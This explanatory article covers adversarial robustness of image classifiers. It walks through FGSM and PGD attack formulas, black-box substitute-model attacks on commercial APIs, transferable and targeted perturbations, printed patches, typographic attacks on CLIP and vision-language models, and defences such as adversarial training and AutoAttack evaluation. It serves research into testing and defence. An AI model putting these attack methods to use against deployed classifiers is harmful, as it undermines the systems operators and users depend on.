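# Robustness failures in narrow AI systems, and whether they predict failures in more capable ones

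## What a robustness failure is and how it is measured

A narrow AI system is a program trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as labelling photographs, transcribing speech, spotting malicious software or playing Go. Many of these systems match or outperform people at their task on average. Average performance is separate from robustness, which *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably when its input changes in some specified way. A robustness failure is a mistake by a system that is otherwise good at its task, on an input that a competent person would handle easily. The subject predates today's neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary of the US standards institute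 NIST, traces attacks on spam filters back to 2004.

### Learning from examples

Most of these systems learn by supervised learning. A developer gathers inputs together with the right answers, or labels, such as a million photographs, each with the name of what it shows. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The training program runs a photograph through the function and computes a number, the loss, which is large when the output disagrees with the label. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the loss smaller, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nobody writes down what a dog looks like, and the model comes to rely on whatever lowered the loss. What it learns is stored in the weights, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that people cannot inspect these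 the way they inspect ordinary program code. Game-playing agents learn from rewards for winning instead of labels, but their training also strengthens whatever worked in the situations that came up.

Before release, the developer measures the model on a test set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training. A good score shows that the model has not merely memorised its training examples, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will handle inputs from other sources. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. It will probably cope with colour pictures, but it has no way to recognise a fish. People can predict that failure, but according to CSET they cannot always guess which other inputs will be meaningfully different for the model.

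### The average case and the worst case

Test accuracy is an average over inputs from one particular source. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, a user who sends it random photographs meets an error about once in a hundred. Someone who can try photographs and keep the ones that fail will probably find one within a few hundred tries, and can then send it every time. The classifier's accuracy on that person's inputs is then zero, although the model has not changed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters on purpose so that a model errs while the true label stays the same. The important feature of such an input is that an adversary supplied it, and it need not be special in any other way.

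Even extensive random testing can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching at least one failure, so they would almost certainly not distinguish this system from one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

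The difference fits in two formulas. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its true label and L for the loss. Average-case performance is the expected loss over the data:

E [ L(f(x), y) ]

The usual worst-case counterpart, which Carlini and colleagues also give, lets an attacker replace each x with the most damaging x′ within a distance ε:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum runs over every x′ closer to x than ε

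The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate the first quantity. The second requires finding a maximum over an enormous set of possible inputs, which is usually intractable, so researchers run the strongest attack they have and report the damage. The real worst case is at least that bad and may be a good deal worse. (The second formula is still an average in one respect: it takes the worst that can happen to each image and then averages over images.)

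### Where failures come from

Deliberate attacks are the most obvious source of robustness failures, but distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, can cause them without an attacker. Owotogbe and colleagues list sensor noise, image compression, weather and slow drift over time. Hendrycks and colleagues use stop signs to show how many unusual cases there are. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or drawn in LEDs, and a driver should ignore one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but a car that drives enough will encounter many of them.

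A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. If nearly every boat in the training photographs sits on water, a classifier can lower its loss about as much by detecting water as by detecting hulls. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that image classifiers seem to get part of their accuracy from features that are specific to one dataset and that people do not notice.

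These sources overlap. A shortcut is a fault inside the model that does no harm until an input arrives in which the cue no longer indicates the right answer. Such an input can come from an accidental shift or a deliberate attack, and one wrong label may have all three explanations.

Robustness failures are easy to confuse with two other problems, lack of skill and a badly specified reward. A classifier that mislabels half of all ordinary photographs lacks skill, and its average score reflects that. A cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dust might learn to empty its bag on the floor and start again, which earns points but isn't what the designer wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues put hard-to-specify goals under a separate heading, alignment. A workable test is whether the system fails by the measure it was trained on. The robot scores high, while a Go program that loses to a weak amateur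 fails at the game it was trained to win. Some cases are hard to place as either reward problems or robustness failures, such as the "competent errors" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, where a digital assistant handles the credit card and the booking correctly but buys a flight to the wrong city.

### Counting failures

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then alters the images within agreed limits, and the classifier labels 45 correctly. Its robust accuracy is 45%. The attack has turned 45 of the 90 correct answers into errors, so the attack success rate is 50%.

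Two classifiers can have the same robust accuracy but different attack success rates. A second classifier with 60 correct answers before the attack and 45 after it also has a robust accuracy of 45%, but its attack success rate is only 25%. It looks twice as resistant by that measure because it had fewer correct answers to begin with. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often, but not always, require the original image to have been classified correctly for an attack to count as a success. Counting all 55 final errors in the first example as successes would give a rate of 55% for the same attack on the same model.

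Robust accuracy also means little unless the attack is reported with it. A weaker attack might have left 80 images correctly classified. The 45 here are the images that this attack, with this budget, could not make the model misclassify.

### Threat models

Researchers therefore state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they can change and what they know. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides attackers' goals into untargeted, where any wrong label is enough, and targeted, where the attacker needs a particular wrong label. In malware detection, the only goal of interest is usually to get a malicious program classified as harmless.

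Researchers disagree most about what the attacker may change. Research on images mostly allows small changes to each pixel, for example up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or eight steps up or down on the usual scale of 0 to 255. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that human labelling is slow and expensive, so it helps to start from an image whose label is known and make a change that should not affect the label. The same work calls this a toy game for basic research and warns against treating it as a model of real attacks.

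Gilmer and colleagues press that objection strongly. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, and doesn't need to make invisible changes because viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border. Carlini and colleagues grant that the small-change setting is very limited, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems right, but a model that withstands small changes may still fail when the video is cropped.

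Attackers can have three levels of knowledge about a model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights. A gray-box attacker can run the model on chosen inputs but cannot see the weights. A black-box attacker has no inside access. Authors differ on the boundary between gray-box and black-box. Vassilev and colleagues count an attacker who can only send queries as black-box, and keep gray-box for partial inside knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. Security engineers prefer white-box tests because a defence that depends on the secrecy of its design fails once the design leaks.

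An adaptive attack is one that researchers design for a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues regard a defence tested only with existing attacks as barely tested, since it may hide the information those attacks rely on without correcting the model's mistakes. An attack transfers when it is built against one model and also succeeds against another. An outsider can therefore train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the result on the real target.

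Two attack success rates are comparable only if the threat models match. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, makes this explicit for these systems. The success rate of a hidden trigger planted during training measures a different risk from the success rate of a printed patch that spoils a task.

### How a system earns the word "superhuman"

Researchers classify a system as sub-human, near-human or superhuman by comparing its average score with people's scores on the same test. The comparison is fairly straightforward in games, because the program can play the best humans. In perception, the result depends on which people are tested, which images are used, how long people may look at them and who decided the right answers.

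ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shows how much this matters. The well-known human error rate of 5.1%, from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), is that of one trained annotator on 1,500 images. A second annotator, with less training, had an error rate of 12.0%. Both had five guesses per image. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues reported that their model surpassed human-level performance on ImageNet, and the claim spread widely.

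Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Allowing five guesses makes some distinctions trivial, because ImageNet has five classes of turtle and a system that recognises only "turtle" can list all five. Allowing one guess and accepting only the official label is too harsh, because a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a screen and a mug. Three of the researchers therefore reviewed 182,597 distinct predictions by 72 models and marked each as right or wrong, so that an image could have several correct labels. Five people then trained on the classes, wrote a guide to the confusing ones and labelled 2,000 images over 28 days. Half the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the six researchers had helped collect earlier by nearly the same procedure.

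| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Weakest of the five people | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Strongest of the five people | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the full ImageNet sample, the best model of 2020 falls within the human range, but on the 590 classes of inanimate objects all five people beat it. The people's errors were mainly on animals, especially the 118 dog breeds. Of the ten images that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. The images that all 72 models got wrong mostly showed objects, including a cup and a nail. On ImageNetV2, every person stayed within one point of their earlier score, while the models dropped by five to eight points. By this measure, the five people were three to nine points better than the models of early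 2015, which had prompted the talk of superhuman vision.

The study is limited by its choice of human participants. All five were authors of the paper, and three had seen the test images during the earlier review, though they then avoided the data for six months. The other two had not seen the images, and both still scored slightly higher than the best model. Five specialists with weeks of practice are also unrepresentative of people in general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes comparing the machine with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least upper secondary education and work under the same instructions and with the same tools. A system could outperform that group and still do worse than Shankar's.

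Whether an answer counts as an error also depends on the labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every answer still scored as an error for a few top models. They found that nearly half were not errors, while about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and estimated that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images had at least one other valid label.

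Correcting the labels helps some models more than others. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, rescored 13 models on 625 of the classes. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at 90%, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, rose from 76% to 82%. On images whose single correct label differed from the original one, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%. EVA-02's lead appears to have come partly from reproducing ImageNet's original labels, including the mistakes.

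The newest human baseline uses questions about images instead of plain labels. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 120 people answer two-choice questions on 960 images under controlled conditions. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question scored 66.9%. People who read the question first and looked as long as they liked scored 81.0%. Of the 20 models tested on the same items, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second. Even the second score understates what people can do, because participants could not zoom in. They scored 60.6% on one benchmark of small details in large pictures, for which the benchmark's creators had reported a human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports that introduced such benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score and only one of the rest mentioned a time limit.

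All of these judgments describe average performance. Carlini and colleagues observe that an attacker can often reduce a classifier's superhuman accuracy to the level of random guessing or lower, using images that people still read correctly. Some of the same tricks can fool people who see the images only briefly. The Go programs that beat every professional but lose to weak opponents are also superhuman only on average.

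## How small changes to an image mislead a classifier

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Finding each change required a slow numerical search. The altered images also misled other networks, including some with a different design or different training examples, so the cause was not specific to one network.

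*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes to an image can mislead a deep network because the network behaves too much like a simple weighted sum. When a sum has very many terms, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the total. Researchers had at first suspected nearly the reverse, that deep networks compute such a complicated function that they make errors in small regions between ordinary images.

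### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest image classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative one "cat", and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score, and the total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

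A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose each weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Changing one input moves the score by about 0.00004. Changing all of them, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight, moves the score by about 5.9. If the classifier turns its score into a probability in the standard way, that is enough to change its output from a 95% probability of "dog" to a 95% probability of "cat".

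Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical total grows with the square root of n, which is 388 here, so they shift the score by only about 0.015. Random noise would have to exceed the whole brightness range to shift the score as much as the aligned change does. A classifier can therefore label a grainy photograph correctly and still mislabel one that looks untouched. If the weights stay the same size, doubling the width and height of the image widens the gap, because it multiplies the aligned shift by four and the random shift by two.

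Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that although deep networks are not weighted sums, designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such components are easier to train. They predicted that an attack that takes little compute and is exact for a linear classifier would also work on deep networks.

### From one step to many

The attack uses the same calculation as training. To train a network, a program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast and in which direction the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes it for all 150,528 inputs.

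The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, keeps only the sign of each answer and moves every input by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x), y) )

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, change its answer with a perturbation as small as the one in the example above. They then ran it on whole test sets. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s got 1.6% of images wrong before the attack and 99% after it. A deeper network that recognised all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

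On MNIST, the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. Changes this large are easy to see, but the digits stay readable because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, changes of up to about a fifth of the pixels' standard deviation produced an error rate of 87%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained digit networks on images with random noise of the same strength as the attack. These networks still failed on 86% to 90% of the FGSM images, as we would expect if the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

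A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the program computes it, so one large step can go astray. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each. The version that became standard is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the budget:

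xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. Take a pixel value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The attack may use any value from 112 to 128. If the random start is 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes 119, 121, 123, 125, 127 and then 129, which projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the pixel turns round. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

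Kurakin and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step attacks on Inception v3, then a strong classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A single step cut its accuracy by about half, even when each pixel value could change by at most 2 out of 255. Raising that limit reduced accuracy little further until about 32 out of 255, beyond which the one-step attack badly degraded the images for people too. Multi-step attacks made finer changes, and one version caused the classifier to mislabel most images even at small limits. Many altered images still misled it after the researchers printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone.

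It is harder to establish how close PGD comes to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues took a handful of images and ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though they granted that rare, more damaging points could exist. Taking more steps can still make an attack stronger. On a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on attacked images (adversarial training), FGSM, which takes one step, left 56.1% of the images correctly classified, while 20 steps of PGD left 45.8%. On an undefended MNIST network, FGSM alone cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

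The success of FGSM supported the linear explanation, but a more direct test went against it. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible images into regions and compute an exact weighted sum within each. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This rules out the literal version. A looser version could still be true, since crossing many boundaries makes little difference if the weights barely change at each. In either case, small changes aligned with the weights still add up, but this does not explain why training produces weights that leave networks so exposed, which is the question later theories start from.

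### Targeted attacks and attacks without the weights

FGSM and PGD as given above are untargeted. On ImageNet they often produce dull errors, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. For a targeted attack, the program computes the loss for the label that the attacker wants and moves the pixels so as to lower it:

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ − α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), target) ) ]

Kurakin and colleagues targeted the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for each image, so a dog could be classified as an aeroplane. Reaching a chosen label usually takes repeated steps. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered one photograph by different combinations of a gradient direction and a random direction, and recorded how five ImageNet networks labelled the results. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible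 labels across all these images, so a single step in one direction will rarely reach a particular label.

An attacker who can only send images and read the labels cannot compute the target classifier's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) got around this by training a substitute network. They started with a few inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and trained the substitute on the labels the target gave them. They then made new inputs by altering the existing ones in the directions where the substitute's output changed fastest, had the target label these too, and repeated the process. Random noise did not work for the new inputs because the substitute learned nothing useful from it. After a few rounds, the substitute divided the classes in roughly the same places as the target, and the researchers used it to design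 their attacks on the target.

The resulting images misled a model hosted by MetaMind 84% of the time, one hosted by Amazon 96% and one hosted by Google 89%. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the Amazon and Google attacks took only 800 queries each. The researchers had created the target models through their own accounts on the companies' services, and the images were small and simple, so the rates are weak evidence about the companies' own products.

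### Transfer between separately trained networks

A substitute is useful only if attacks transfer from it to the target. Liu and colleagues tested this on five larger networks, using 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. They built attacks on one network and tried them on the other four. They also built attacks on four networks at once and tried them on the fifth.

| Result on a network that played no part in building the attack | Built on one network | Built on four networks |
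|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: images still classified correctly | 5–39% | 0–6% |
| Targeted: images given the attacker's label | 0–4% | 11–46% |
| Typical change per pixel value, untargeted (scale 0–255) | about 23 | about 17 |
| Typical change per pixel value, targeted (scale 0–255) | about 23 | about 30 |

It was easy to make another network give a wrong answer, but hard to make it give a particular wrong answer unless the attack had already worked on several networks. The changes behind these results had a typical size two to four times the maximum that a budget of 8/255 allows. Changes with a typical size below 2/255 misled the network they were built on but did not transfer well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attacks transfer between networks, but weak evidence that they do so when the changes are invisible.

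Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. They judged that the service gave labels unrelated to the picture for 76% of the images made using several networks and 57% of those made using one. It gave a label close to the target for only 18% and 2% of them, respectively.

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by saying that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that misleads one also misleads the others. In one of their tests on digits, when a linear classifier and a deep network both misread an altered image, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Results on ImageNet count against this explanation, because Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost at right angles to one another, so the networks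 did not share one most damaging direction. At least around the photograph that Liu and colleagues mapped, the networks did share the location of the boundary between right and wrong answers, so a change large enough to cross one network's boundary tends to cross the others' as well.

### Rotations

Tilting a photograph by a few degrees makes little difference to a person, but it changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the usual limit on small changes excludes rotations. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's size. They tried 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image, and counted the classifier as wrong if any combination misled it. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

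The attacker here controls only three numbers: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. The argument about thousands of aligned changes does not obviously apply, so this fragility seems to need another explanation. Gradients are also a poor guide, because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary, and an attack that climbs the nearest one often misses the worst case. Trying many combinations worked much better, and it requires only the classifier's predictions. A tester who relied on gradients would have rated these models as much safer than they are.

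Ordinary use can cause the same failures, because cameras are often tilted and objects off-centre. Engstrom and colleagues found that even random rotations and shifts could lower accuracy by up to 30%. They also found that making a classifier resistant to pixel changes did not make it resistant to rotations, and that combining the two kinds of attack lowered accuracy more than either did alone.

### Patches

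Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the demand that a change be hard to see. Their attack replaces a small area of the picture with a printed sticker and leaves the rest alone. PGD computes a new change for every image, whereas the patch has to work in scenes that the attacker has never seen. The program therefore looks for the patch p that maximises an average:

E [ log P(target | image with p inserted) ]

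The average covers many photographs and random positions, sizes and angles of the patch. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch beside the banana as a sticker, the classifier answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues suspect that the patch works because of how the classification task is set up. A training photograph may show several things but carries only one label, so the network learns to label whatever stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster, inserted in the same way, was much less effective, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. As a sticker, the patch also fooled a phone app that they had not used to build it, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

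An attacker can design a patch without knowing the scene, the lighting or the camera angle, so one person can design it and others can print it. Patches also get around defences that guarantee stable answers only for small changes to each pixel. People can see the patch, but Brown and colleagues note that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that a person who noticed the patch might take it for art.

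### Written words

CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images paired with text. It classifies a picture by how well various written labels match it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) first described how words inside the picture can mislead it. Individual units in the network respond to an idea in any form. One reacts to both pictures of piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and writing "$$$" over a photograph of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank. When the researchers taped a paper reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP labeled the apple an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it was more confident in this answer than it had been in the correct one.

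These typographic attacks require only pen and paper, with no gradients or access to the model. Unlike the perturbation in an FGSM image, which means nothing to a person, the word on the apple is legible text. CLIP reads it correctly but mistakes it for the identity of the object. An older classifier that could not read would have been immune, so CLIP's ability to read made it vulnerable in a new way.

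The choice of labels may cause some of these errors. If the only labels are "apple" and "iPod", CLIP cannot classify an image as an apple with a note on it, and users found that better-worded labels reduced the errors considerably. This makes the failure milder than it first appears, but a developer has to anticipate the trick to provide the right labels.

### Undefended models in 2025 and 2026

Since these experiments, many image models have adopted the transformer, a design that relates all parts of an image to one another, and many are now components of systems that answer questions in words. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) still lists adversarial changes among the weaknesses of such models, along with distribution shift and distorted images. This is unsurprising, because developers still train these models with gradients, so anyone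 who holds the weights can compute gradients for the pixels in the same way.

Attacks built on one model can also still work on others. Gupta and Passerone describe targeted attacks that researchers built on CLIP and then used against large vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. When combined with queries to the target model, these attacks often produced the response the attacker wanted. Liu's single-network attacks in 2016 almost never did, but the two threat models differ too much for a direct comparison.

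Researchers have measured how misleading written words affect many models. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs of real objects with misleading words attached. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports the overall result of those tests as an average 26% drop in accuracy across 99 vision-language models. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the attacks still worked on the leading models of 2025, especially those with a vulnerable image component. Pairing that component with a larger language model reduced the errors and improved the system's understanding of the text in the picture.

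## How far training and certification protect image classifiers

The main defence against small pixel changes is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with FGSM in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form with PGD in 2017. The best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, has since risen from their 45.8% to about 75%, and the newer figure was measured against a stronger attack. These gains took a great deal of computation, and the networks lost some accuracy on ordinary images.

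### Training on attacked images

Where ordinary training lowers the average loss, adversarial training looks for weights θ that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum runs over every change δ within the budget

In practice the training program alternates between the two parts. It takes a batch of photographs and runs PGD on each one, which approximates the maximum. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and moves on to the next batch. The network has now changed slightly, so the program has to compute new attacks against it. A fixed stock of attacked images would only teach the network to resist changes aimed at an earlier version of itself. (Developers have tried a similar method on Go programs, with a trained opponent in place of PGD.)

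Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to generating these attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the compute in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on an image. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which is equivalent to about two forward passes, so the total is 3. Each step of PGD takes a forward pass and a backward pass that is equivalent to only about one, because it computes gradients only for the pixels. Ten steps therefore take 20. Their method also compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the original, which adds one pass during the attack and brings the final weight update to 6. The total is 27, or nine times the compute of an ordinary step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting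 Adversarial Training at Scale*, quote a range of 3 to 30 times for building a robust network.

Adversarial training with one attack step instead of ten saves most of the computation, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack and abruptly loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The only method that did better in the same comparison used several attack steps and several times as much computation.

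### Defences that hide the gradient

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but a good number looked strong only because they disabled the attack used to test them. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose how to alter the image. The attack fails, but the network is no better at recognising images. An attacker who pushes enough pixels to the next brightness level can still make it misclassify the image.

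If a defence relies on rounding, an adaptive attack keeps the rounding when running the network but ignores it when computing the gradient. If the defence relies on randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Adversarial images made against another network can still work, as can searches that repeatedly query the defended network, since neither needs the defended network's gradients.

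*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, describes the best-known case. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues identified hidden gradients as a systematic problem and broke seven defences from a single conference, ICLR. The problem has since returned in new forms, including in diffusion-based purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean each picture before classification by adding noise and then removing it. Earlier tests had computed gradients incorrectly through the many cleaning steps and sampled too few random draws. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults in 2025, the defence's apparent robustness collapsed, even in versions that took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Talluri also reports that TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some settings, so a defence can hide them even if its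 designer didn't intend it to.

### A standard attack and a public ranking

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning by the tester. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that gives the image a different label. The fourth, Square Attack, randomly alters square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, so it works even when gradients are hidden. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and, according to Talluri, found lower robust accuracy than earlier tests had in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

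RobustBench, a public ranking that started soon afterwards, scores every entry with AutoAttack. The ranking restricts the kinds of defence it accepts, to exclude those that only obstruct gradients, and allows results from adaptive attacks where AutoAttack seems too weak. Using the same attacks on every entry made the scores comparable, but a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to each new defence. Talluri cites a later attack that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models.

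The ranking also tests each model against one kind of change at a time. A separate benchmark tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

### The best results so far

The table shows the highest RobustBench entries listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and one higher ImageNet result that is not on that list. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

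| Test | Budget | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet, best RobustBench entry | 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| ImageNet, Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | 71.0 | 83.9 |

All three RobustBench records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a filter inside networks that have already gone through adversarial training. For each internal signal, the filter records the average value over the training images and replaces any value close to that average with the average. This removes small variations that carry little information about the label but that an attacker can exploit. On CIFAR-10 the filter raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points.

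The filter also flattens the gradient, much as rounding does, so part of the improvement could not be real. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and report that black-box attacks also succeeded less often against the filtered networks. An adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy slightly but left it well above the original network's. The true figure on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably between 73.7% and 75.3%. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so this record has stood for two years.

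The higher ImageNet result came from scale. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web, while nearly all the ImageNet entries on RobustBench use only ImageNet's own 1.3 million. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on very small versions of the images with weak attacks, then finished with a short period at full size with stronger ones. The run still took about 15 times the computation of the previous best. The network was also more resistant than earlier ones to kinds of change it had not trained on. When changes were limited by their Euclidean size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values), it labelled 70.4% of images correctly, compared with about 56% for the best earlier networks trained on the same kind of attack as this one.

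### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. Bunzel collected that second score for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench rankings. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the models lose on average.

| Test and budget | Robust models | Behind an ordinary network of the same or a similar design | Behind the best ordinary network |
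|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean size 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the average network made robust to perturbations of 8/255 mislabels about one unaltered image in eight, while a comparable standard network mislabels about one in 20. A user who rarely faces an attacker may reasonably prefer the standard network. The newest robust models lose less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 record holder for robustness is 5.9 points behind the best standard network, which scores 99.5%.

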